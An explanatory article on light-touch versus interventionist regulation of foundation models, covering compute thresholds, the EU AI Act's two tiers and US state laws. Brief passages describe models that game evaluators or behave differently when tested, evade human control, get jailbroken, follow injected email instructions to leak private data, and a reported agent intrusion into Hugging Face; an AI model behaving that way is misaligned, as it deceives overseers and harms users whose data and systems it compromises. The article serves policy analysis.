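# Light-touch and interventionist regulation of foundation models, and the case for focusing on the largest developers

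## What a rule on AI can attach to

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". The same model can be used in a chatbot, a coding assistant and a tool that summarises patient records, and the company that trained it may have built none of them. Since about 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have argued over which of the companies involved the law should bind, and how strictly. Supporters of light-touch regulation want rules that cover few parties or require little of them, typically disclosure. Supporters of interventionist regulation want the state to be able to set binding safety standards, require approval or stop a model's release.

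### From the first training run to the hospital

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example. It is old by the standards of December 2026 and is now useful mainly for calculations, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) gives figures on its size and training that companies often keep private.

To build Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's engineers first gathered about 15.6 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and trained the model to predict the next token in each passage. When a prediction was wrong, the training software adjusted the model's 405 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that set how strongly parts of the network affect one another. This first large training run is called pre-training. For a leading model, it uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International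 AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

After pre-training, a model encodes a great deal about language but does not follow instructions. In post-training, Meta trained its model further on sample answers and on human judgements of which answers were better, trained it to use software tools, and added safety measures. Meta is the upstream developer for both stages, or the model's "provider" in EU terms.

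A rule can also attach to how a developer releases a model. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send in questions over the internet. Meta made Llama an open-weight model, so anyone who accepts the licence can download the weights and run them elsewhere. A developer cannot recall weights that others have copied, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that develops a model and uploads it to someone else's website remains the provider and so remains responsible for it.

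Suppose a medical-software company downloads Meta's Llama and trains it further on hospital discharge notes. This further training, called tuning or fine-tuning, changes what a model does using far less data than the first training run. The company might instead leave the weights alone and add a search function, a filter for bad outputs or access to a records database. In either case it is a downstream developer, and it sells an AI system, meaning a model plus the parts that turn it into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on models such as GPT-5. The software company is responsible for the system, while Meta remains responsible for the model inside it. A rival might train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.

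Finally, a hospital buys the tool and its doctors start using it. The hospital is the deployer, which Article 3 of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines as a body using an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that screens loan applications with another product built on the same weights is also a deployer. The hospital decides which patients' records go in and whether a doctor checks what comes out. Meta cannot see any of this once the weights are on someone else's machines. Roles depend on what an organisation does, so one organisation can hold several. A hospital that tuned Llama itself would be both a downstream developer and a deployer.

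### Counting the computation

Many of the laws in dispute depend on how much arithmetic went into a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. (It is an amount, and should not be confused with FLOP per second, which is a chip's speed.) The standard estimate is:

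training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 goes back to Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For each token, the model first makes its prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The software then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes roughly twice as much, or four operations. For Llama 3.1 405B the sum is

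6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which matches Meta's own figure. The result lies above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and below the 10²⁶ that California and New York use.

In a "mixture-of-experts" model, only a fraction of the parameters are used for each token, and the formula should count only those. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time. Over 17 trillion tokens, that gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about thirty times too high and wrongly place the model above the EU line.

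A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually achieved. The Commission's example is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 50% utilisation, that is about 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%.

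Which compute counts toward the total is partly a legal choice. The Commission's systemic-risk test counts pre-training, the developer's own tuning and the generation of private artificial training data. It leaves out safety testing, failed experiments and, in distillation, the compute that went into the stronger model. California and New York also count tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Inference compute, which a model uses each time it answers, is separate from this total, although newer "reasoning" systems get better results by using more of it.

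Most tuning takes far less compute than the original training. By the same formula, the medical-software company would use about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to tune all of Llama's parameters on a billion tokens, less than one ten-thousandth of Meta's original run. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider in its own right when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama, that would mean tuning on some 5 trillion tokens. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently reach this threshold and describes the criterion as "primarily forward-looking".

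### Why laws use stand-ins

Legislators worry about what an AI model might do or help someone do, but that is hard to measure and harder to write into a statute. So laws use a proxy, which is something easy to measure that tends to go along with the thing that matters. A minimum driving age, for example, is a proxy for judgement at the wheel. The measurable condition that brings a model or a company under a law, such as an amount of compute or revenue, is the law's trigger, or threshold.

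The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but chose it because it combines model size and the amount of data in a single number, and because developers can estimate it fairly easily. Developers plan their chip use in advance, so they can usually tell before training ends whether they will exceed a threshold. Toner and Fist, two researchers who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, add that compute correlates strongly with capability within a given type of model, and that a high threshold exempts small developers because they could not afford the training run.

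Any proxy will catch some things it should not and miss others. A program that only transcribes speech might take 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the amount that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model, but the guidelines put it out of scope because it is a narrow tool. A threshold also gives people a reason to stay just under it. Toner and Fist point to the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. A developer facing strict duties above a compute threshold would have a similar incentive to count its compute in ways that keep the total below it.

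The term "frontier model" has a related problem, because it has two meanings, which Toner and Fist distinguish. It ordinarily means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the models it refers to keep changing. It can also mean any model above some level of risk. A fixed legal threshold is closer to the second meaning, because as the field advances, the threshold covers models that are no longer among the most capable.

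### Whom a rule covers, and how much it requires

Suppose the medical software company's version of Llama leaves a drug allergy out of a patient's summary. Use-based regulation depends on what people use a system for, such as medical care, hiring or lending, and would cover the hospital and probably the software company. Model-based regulation depends on a property of the model, so a rule triggered at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute would cover Meta. Entity-based regulation depends on a property of the company, such as its revenue or research spending. It would also cover Meta, but not a start-up that had trained an identical model. A rule on companies that fine-tune models would cover the software company whatever the size of the original model.

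Legislators can combine these. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became California's law on frontier models, describes two triggers. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must provide a basic report, and one that also has annual revenue above $500 million must do considerably more. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier laws also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

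How much a rule requires is a separate matter. The main options, in rough order of strictness, look like this when the party covered is an upstream developer such as Meta:

| Option | What it means for the developer | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | It makes safety promises that no law enforces | The safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated in 2025, by the count of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
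| Disclosure | It must publish or report how it handles risk | California's SB 53 |
| Outside audits | It must let an independent body check its work | A requirement for audits from 2030, which legislators cut from SB 53 |
| Binding standards | It must reach a level of safety that the state sets | The EU duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Power to stop a release | An authority can order it to hold back or withdraw a model | The European Commission's power to have a model recalled from the market |
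| Licence | It needs permission before it trains or releases a model | A proposal that came up in the workshops of Toner and Fist |

The order is only rough, because a disclosure law with large fines could burden a company more than a licence that the state grants to nearly everyone. Binding standards also vary in how specific they are. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a broad principle, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, with a specific rule that developers must test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. The specific rule is more predictable and easier to enforce, but it goes out of date faster. The power to withdraw a model is much less useful once the developer has published the weights, so for open-weight models like Llama, when the regulator can act matters as much as whether it has the power.

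"Light-touch" can describe an answer to either question, and people who use the term seldom say which they mean. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, contrasts "light-touch" with "heavy-handed" regulation in its advice to the Congress elected that November. One issue Congress has to settle is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. A preemptive law could be light-touch in one sense, both or neither.

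Whether a bill counts as light-touch can depend heavily on whether the term refers to coverage or burden, as California's SB 1047 shows. State Senator Scott Wiener promoted the bill, which was earlier and tougher than SB 53, as light-touch in 2024. Sometimes he meant its coverage: "We're not looking to cover startups", he said in remarks that Transformer, an AI newsletter, reported. At other times the 

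claim was about burden, as when the Office of Senator Scott Wiener called the bill a "light touch, commonsense measure" that wrote into law what the largest companies had already promised to do. The description was fair on coverage, since the bill reached only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but it was much harder to defend on burden. Developers would have had to test for significant risks, limit the ones they found and build in a "full shutdown" capability, as Fortune (2024) reported. They would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if models under their direct control caused harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

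When the Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" a year later, it was referring to the burden on companies, since the bill relied on transparency and prescribed no particular standards for what they disclosed. The amendments that removed the audits had also narrowed the bill's coverage by raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

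## The case for regulating uses and leaving models alone

Supporters of use-based regulation would leave Meta free to train and release Llama, and would place legal duties on those who use it. Many favour strict rules for its use in medicine or lending. They doubt that lawmakers can reduce harm by regulating the model itself.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early version of the case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was replying to "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper that proposed safety standards and licensing for the most capable models. Howard argued that a foundation model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can make a pen that can't be used to write a blackmail letter. In his view, a developer that had to guarantee a safe model could comply only by keeping the weights private and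 selling access through a narrow, supervised service. A safety standard for models would therefore ban open release in practice, even if legislators never mentioned it.

Howard thought limiting full access to a few companies would be worse than the original problem. Their staff could tune the weights, study them and use them to build the next model, while everyone else could use only a restricted chat window. If AI became as powerful as the white paper warned it could, that imbalance would be dangerous, and a licensing board would make it permanent by deciding who could compete. He preferred to let many people have the models because he thought most would use them "to create, and to protect". His argument assumes that defenders could hold off attackers, and he cited the history of open-source software as support.

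He proposed instead to apply the law when someone connects a model to something. He argued that training a model cannot be a harmful act because a model only turns numbers into other numbers. He wanted legislators to regulate high-risk applications, hold people liable for the harm they cause, and require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, with safety checks before some connections. If criminals could make a pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, he thought the state should secure the printers, a big job but a smaller one than policing every computer.

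This argument is a serious objection to requiring a licence or a guarantee of safety, but a much weaker one to a disclosure law like California's SB 53. Howard himself supported disclosure rules. He also expected that volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train large models, which would make limits on compute unenforceable. But leading developers still rely on large clusters of specialised chips, which are much easier for a regulator to find.

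### Why context matters

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case for this position in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They used the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to look at an attachment. Nothing in that text is malicious, and the criminal never shows the model the attachment, which is. A developer could therefore stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

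They found the same pattern in disinformation, where a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. So they concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly where the attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work on a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.

The phishing example holds however capable models become, but Narayanan and Kapoor's example of biological weapons is less secure. In 2024 they wrote that the relevant information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. That reasoning gets weaker if a model can guide a novice through the laboratory work. They anticipated this objection, arguing that most questions along the way would concern ordinary biology, so a model that refused them all would be useless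 to biologists. A legislator might still accept that loss to prevent a sufficiently bad outcome.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim was mainly about misuse, and they thought it applied less strongly to accidents and other failures. They made exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they still saw some value in work on making models safer.

Context matters for honest users too. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the same two writers, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but poorly once hospitals used it. A regulator would have been wrong to approve it on the test results. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) gives one reason why this happens. A model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals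 may become unreliable when a rural clinic in sub-Saharan Africa uses it on its own records. Because the same weights can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another, no single risk level describes them.

Frazier, a legal scholar, and Reddie, a public policy researcher, compare the choice to regulating traffic. A heavy Ford truck driven at 10 mph by a careful driver is less dangerous than a small Fiat driven at 90 mph by a teenager, and speed limits apply to both. The comparison is good, but it supports their case less than they want, because road law also requires manufacturers to meet safety standards before they sell a vehicle. Their own proposal also goes beyond regulating uses. They want developers to disclose where their training data came from, how old it is and which uses it suits, and they would allow a compute threshold to trigger closer scrutiny as long as it was not the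 main trigger.

Another argument is that existing law already covers many of the harms. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a bank that refuses a loan must give the applicant a notice, whether a clerk or a program made the decision. Discrimination in hiring is illegal whether or not the employer uses software. A new law on models would add little here, though an applicant who does not know that a program ranked her can hardly complain about it. Requiring the employer or bank to tell her could close that gap without regulating the model's developer.

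By late 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were putting more weight on society's ability to absorb shocks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect very capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want "a broad portfolio of defenses", with resilience at the centre and alignment (making models behave as intended) as only one part. This fits well with rules on uses, but it is not an argument for leaving models alone, because the upstream developer has to do the alignment work.

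### The European negotiation of 2023

The EU AI Act began as a law about how AI is used. The Commission's 2021 proposal borrowed from product safety law and reserved its strict duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added requirements for foundation models, and by the autumn of 2023 these were one of the hardest points in the negotiation.

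Google set out its objections that October in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. It asked legislators to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications and to leave the most advanced models to a code of practice written with industry. It rejected triggers based on compute, training data or the number of users. It pointed out that two developers might use the same number of FLOP while only one cleaned its data and tested for safety. A model with few users might also matter a great deal if those users made decisions in a critical sector.

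Google had an obvious interest in this, since a use-based law would place most of the duties on its customers. It also conceded in its paper that risk is driven by "the a priori presence of harmful capabilities", which is a fact about the model. A strict supporter of use-based rules would not concede this. If the law had to have an extra tier, Google wanted models assigned to it based on tests of their capabilities. It compared these tests to crash tests, which examine a car before anyone drives it.

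In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that came close to leaving models alone. They argued that the risk lay in applications of AI and not in the technology, and proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, initially without penalties. On 1 December Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies foundation models, described the idea as "mandatory self-regulation" and summarised the positions of the parties to the debate. The Commission and Spain, which then chaired the Council of member states, wanted two tiers of duties. The French developer Mistral AI complained about the burden of the Act. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, wanted requirements on foundation models. Many such companies build on other developers' models, so they could become responsible for any duty that the law removed from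 those developers.

The Stanford centre called it "myopic" to put every burden on application developers, because the providers of foundation models often have the bargaining power to dictate contracts. A small software company cannot make a large developer disclose what is in its training data. The centre proposed disclosure for all commercial foundation models and audits for a high-impact tier. It suggested assigning models to that tier by measures such as the number of downstream users or high-risk applications, so a model's use would have determined whether the model itself was audited.

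In December 2023, the negotiators agreed to keep the rules on high-risk uses and add two tiers of binding duties for models, with compute as the initial test for the upper tier. They also kept the codes, but in a reduced role, as a way for developers to show that they meet the duties.

### Risks that a deployer cannot find

Suppose the hospital does everything a use-based law could reasonably ask. It compares a sample of discharge summaries with the original notes, trains its doctors to check them and records the errors. These checks will catch a tool that often leaves out allergies, but they are much less likely to catch a model that learned in training to give answers that look right to an evaluator, or one that behaves well in tests but differently in some rare situation. The hospital sees a few hundred outputs, has no access to the training data or the judgements that shaped the model,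 and could not retrain the model if it found a fault. The same fault would be in the bank's product and every other product built on those weights.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) places this problem within safety engineering. Engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on a given type of road at a given speed. Research on frontier models also deals with hazards that aren't tied to a particular application, including a model's ability to evade human control. A law that applies only when somebody uses an AI system for hiring or medicine doesn't naturally cover such hazards, and it may not apply at all while the developer is running the model internally.

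Howard answers that a model, deceptive or not, can do nothing without access to something that matters, so the law should control that access. This precaution is useful for a hospital deciding whether to let software change prescriptions. It is harder to rely on when millions of people give AI agents access to their email, files and bank accounts, because somebody would have to supervise each connection, and the people granting access know less about the model than its developer does. Narayanan and Kapoor can more easily reply that they never applied their claim in full to failures of this kind.

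*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 response to their essay, suggests deciding case by case whether a safety measure belongs in the model, in the system around it or in the setting where people use it. That seems right, and it refutes the view that the law should never regulate models. The case for regulating uses still holds for harms like biased lending, which the deployer knows the most about and can do the most to prevent.

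### Texas and the reach of a use rule

A law on uses can also bind far more people than a law on models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged a version of this when they wrote that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". House Bill 1709, which the Republican state representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced in Texas for the 2025 session, shows how many people such a law could bind.

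The bill attached duties to "high-risk" AI systems, roughly those that could be a "substantial factor" in consequential decisions about people. Developers, distributors and deployers would all have had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Littler's *Texas Joins Fray and Enacts AI Legislation*. A deployer would have needed a risk management policy and an impact assessment before it used such a system. It would then have had to repeat the assessment twice a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, as K&L Gates' *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act and Its Potential Impact on Employers* (2025) explains.

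Suppose the hospital advertises for nurses on a social media platform, where software chooses who sees the advertisement. People who never see it will not apply. If choosing the audience counted as a consequential decision about employment, and the software as a substantial factor in it, the hospital would be the deployer of a high-risk AI system. To advertise a job, it might then have needed an impact assessment for software that it did not build and could not inspect. A court might have accepted the argument that the hospital had only bought advertising space, but a cautious legal department would probably have written the assessment anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the bill also required such platforms to stop advertisers from deploying AI systems that could expose their users to algorithmic discrimination.

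Updates would have added to the work. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, wrote on his blog that frontier language models undergo substantial modifications "almost monthly", so companies could expect to rewrite their compliance documents constantly. If he was right about what counted as a modification, a deployer that assessed several updates together would have needed about four assessments a year for each tool, while one that assessed every update separately, on top of the regular reviews, could have needed fourteen. Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan later argued that frontier rules should apply to the largest developers.

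Defenders of use-based rules can reply that these were faults of drafting, and the Texas legislature did remove most of them. The version that became law in June 2025 dropped the impact assessments for private employers and their duty to tell applicants about AI, according to K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act Signed* (2025). The law still regulates uses, but its discrimination provision prohibits only developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. It would therefore be hard to apply to a hiring tool that rejects older applicants because of an unnoticed pattern in old data. Texas made its rule cheap to comply with largely by no longer trying to prevent accidental discrimination, which had motivated the original bill.

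### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado has tried to find a middle course. Its 2024 act, which required users of AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. Senators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal against state AI laws named the 2024 act, although Colorado had already repealed it.

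The new law's duties begin on 1 January 2027. They apply to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the tool's developer must document its intended uses, training data and known limitations. The deployer must tell people that it uses the tool and, if the decision goes against someone, explain the tool's role within 30 days. That person can correct factual errors in the data and ask for a human to review the decision.

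The loan applicant from the earlier example would get all of this from the bank, although a notice the bank already sends under federal credit law can satisfy the duty to explain. Meta would probably have no duties for having trained the underlying model. The law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, imposes documentation duties on a developer only if it marketed, configured or licensed the technology for such decisions. A general chatbot is excluded if nobody intends it for such decisions and its terms of use forbid them. A landlord who used the chatbot to rank tenants anyway would probably lose that exclusion and take on a deployer's duties.

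The law also excludes advertising, so the hospital could advertise for nurses on social media without being covered. These exclusions also exempt some risky tools. Software that only summarises information for a person to review is exempt, so the tool that left out a patient's drug allergy probably is too. Medical negligence law would have to cover that case.

Colorado's law still applies broadly despite its narrower definitions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that it covers organisations of any size, including non-profits, whereas California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, exempt many smaller businesses. But only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law, and until 2030 the office must first give a company 60 days to correct any violation that can be fixed.

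The attorney general must adopt rules on the explanations and the human review by 1 January, the day the duties begin. The office published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a delay of at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

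## The case for rules on the most capable models

Colorado's legislators had to list the decisions their law would cover, such as hiring and lending. Someone who asks a chatbot for help growing a pathogen or breaking into a power company's network is making none of those decisions and would be unlikely to comply with a duty to send notices. Because of cases like these, supporters of model-based regulation want the law to bind the developers of the most capable models before release, however people later use the models.

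*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that Howard was answering, gave the argument its standard form. Its 24 listed authors worked at universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. The definition covers possible abilities because much of what the paper proposes has to happen before anyone knows whether a particular model has them. It excludes narrow programs, such as one that searches for toxic molecules, because their makers know what the programs do, so targeted laws and ordinary liability can deal with them.

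### Why act before release

The argument starts from the fact that a developer does not fully know what its new model can do. As developers add compute and data, a model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly, but particular skills may improve less steadily. Anderljung and colleagues cite language models that abruptly got better at unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi once they were large enough. Other researchers doubted that these jumps were real. The argument holds either way, because users also find new abilities after release. They discovered that, without any change to its weights, a model solves more problems when told to reason step by step, and does better still with a calculator or a search engine. A developer could not have tested for everything beforehand either, since a general-purpose model might do too many tasks to try them all.

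This is a problem for laws on uses, which usually list the uses they cover, because legislators can add a use only after somebody has thought of it. Nobody can say who will want an ability that nobody knows about, so rules on identifiable users in a few safety-critical sectors may miss some of the worst cases. Criminals and hostile states are also much harder to regulate than banks. A supporter of use-based rules can answer that criminal law needs no list, since releasing a pathogen is a crime whatever tools the culprit used. But prosecution comes after the release, which is too late for a harm on that scale.

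Second, safeguards can be bypassed. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. Attacks can also come from someone other than the user. For example, an email can contain text that looks harmless to the recipient but that an AI assistant treats as an instruction to send out the recipient's private data.

Anderljung and colleagues also concede that whether an output does harm may depend almost entirely on context the developer cannot see, a point Narayanan and Kapoor later made with their phishing email. Narayanan and Kapoor looked to downstream defences, but Anderljung and colleagues conclude that a developer who cannot make a model safe to release should sometimes restrict it or hold it back. Email filters seem the better answer to phishing, but biological weapons are a harder case. Anderljung and colleagues want DNA synthesis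 companies to screen for worrying sequences, much as Howard wanted the state to secure DNA printers, but they want this in addition to rules on models.

The third step concerns how quickly capabilities spread. In 2023 creating one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build it. They might get hold of one because its developer published the weights, a competitor reproduced it or somebody stole it. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its first Llama model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The next month a Stanford team tried to recreate ChatGPT by tuning that Llama model on the outputs of an OpenAI model. The tuning cost less than $600, although the imitation fell short of the original. Some models take longer to copy. Researchers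 needed about two years to publish an open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

Nobody can recall model weights once others have copied them, so the last dependable time to apply a rule is before release, when the developer is the one able to act. Some duties have to start even earlier, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use new models internally. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers test for dangerous abilities, let outside experts check the work, use the results to decide whether and how to release the model, and monitor it afterwards. They also discuss the licences that Howard attacked, but they would reserve these for the highest-risk activities and thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive.

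If users discover some abilities only after release, as the first step of the argument holds, tests before release will miss them. The proposed answer is to repeat the assessment when something new turns up. That works while the developer runs the model on its own computers, but a new assessment is of little use once the weights are public. The argument therefore tends to favour keeping the most capable models closed, as Howard feared. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good, but they think frontier models may need tighter handling until developers can show that release is safe.

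The third step also limits what a rule can achieve. The white paper estimates that competitors commonly reproduce a new result within one or two years. If that is right, restricting the leading developer does little more than gain time, and the amount depends on how fast cheaper models catch up.

The argument gained some support in July 2026, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, calls it the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. One case cannot show how common such failures are. But a list of sensitive uses would have covered this one only if legislators had anticipated that an AI agent might break into another company unexpectedly.

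### The two layers of the EU AI Act

The compromise that EU negotiators reached in December 2023 resembles the white paper's proposals but leaves out the licence. Its lower layer applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, which matters most to small firms like the medical-software company. Finally, it must adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission, developers that release a model under a genuinely free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties but still need the copyright policy and the summary.

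The upper layer is for models with "systemic risk". Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, such risks are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

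Providers of these models have four more duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and misuse. These duties apply even if the provider publishes the model's weights.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page makes capability, rather than compute, the legal test for this layer, but adds a presumption that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. A developer that uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on badly chosen data and ends up with a mediocre model must still notify the Commission. Under the procedure on the Commission's *Article 52* page, the notice is due within two weeks of the developer passing the threshold, or learning that it will. In practice, this will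 often be before training ends.

With that notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception, for example by submitting test results showing that it falls well short of the most advanced models. The extra duties apply from when the model crosses the threshold, so a developer can't delay them by making a weak case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the developer.

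This partly answers Google's complaint that two developers might use the same number of FLOP with different results, because the more careful developer can try to convince the Commission of the difference. But the Act allows this argument only "exceptionally", so a developer that merely cleaned its data and tested well cannot count on succeeding.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It must show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute. Trinity Large's developer, for example, would owe none of the four extra duties unless the Commission designated the model. A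 developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must give new reasons.

The figure of 10²⁵ therefore mainly determines who has the burden of proof. The developer must show that a model above it does not belong in the upper layer, while the Commission must show that a model below it does. The Commission must also amend the figure when technical progress requires it.

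### What the EU can enforce in December 2026

Model providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The law firm Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum rises with turnover above €500 million.

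Legislators also amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the main rules on high-risk uses but did not change the timetable for models.

| Rules | When they apply | Enforceable in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models that reached the EU market on or after 2 August 2025 | Since 2 August 2025 | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models already on the EU market before then | From 2 August 2027 | Not yet |
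| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | From 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Not yet |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 | Not yet |

As a result, the AI Act's rules on new models are now enforceable, while its main rules on high-risk uses are a year or more away. Bans on some practices, such as manipulative systems, and most duties to tell people they are dealing with AI are also enforceable. The bank that screens loan applications has no high-risk duties under the Act until December 2027, but the developer of the model inside its product may already have to answer to the Commission, depending on when the model came out. Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, but it came out before August 2025, so Meta has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

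The Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for overseeing AI systems made by the same company or corporate group as the model they are built on, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and some high-risk uses, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Under this rule, the AI Office would generally oversee ChatGPT, while a national authority would normally oversee a product that another firm builds on an OpenAI model.

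The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received requests, most of which were not yet in informal contact with the office.

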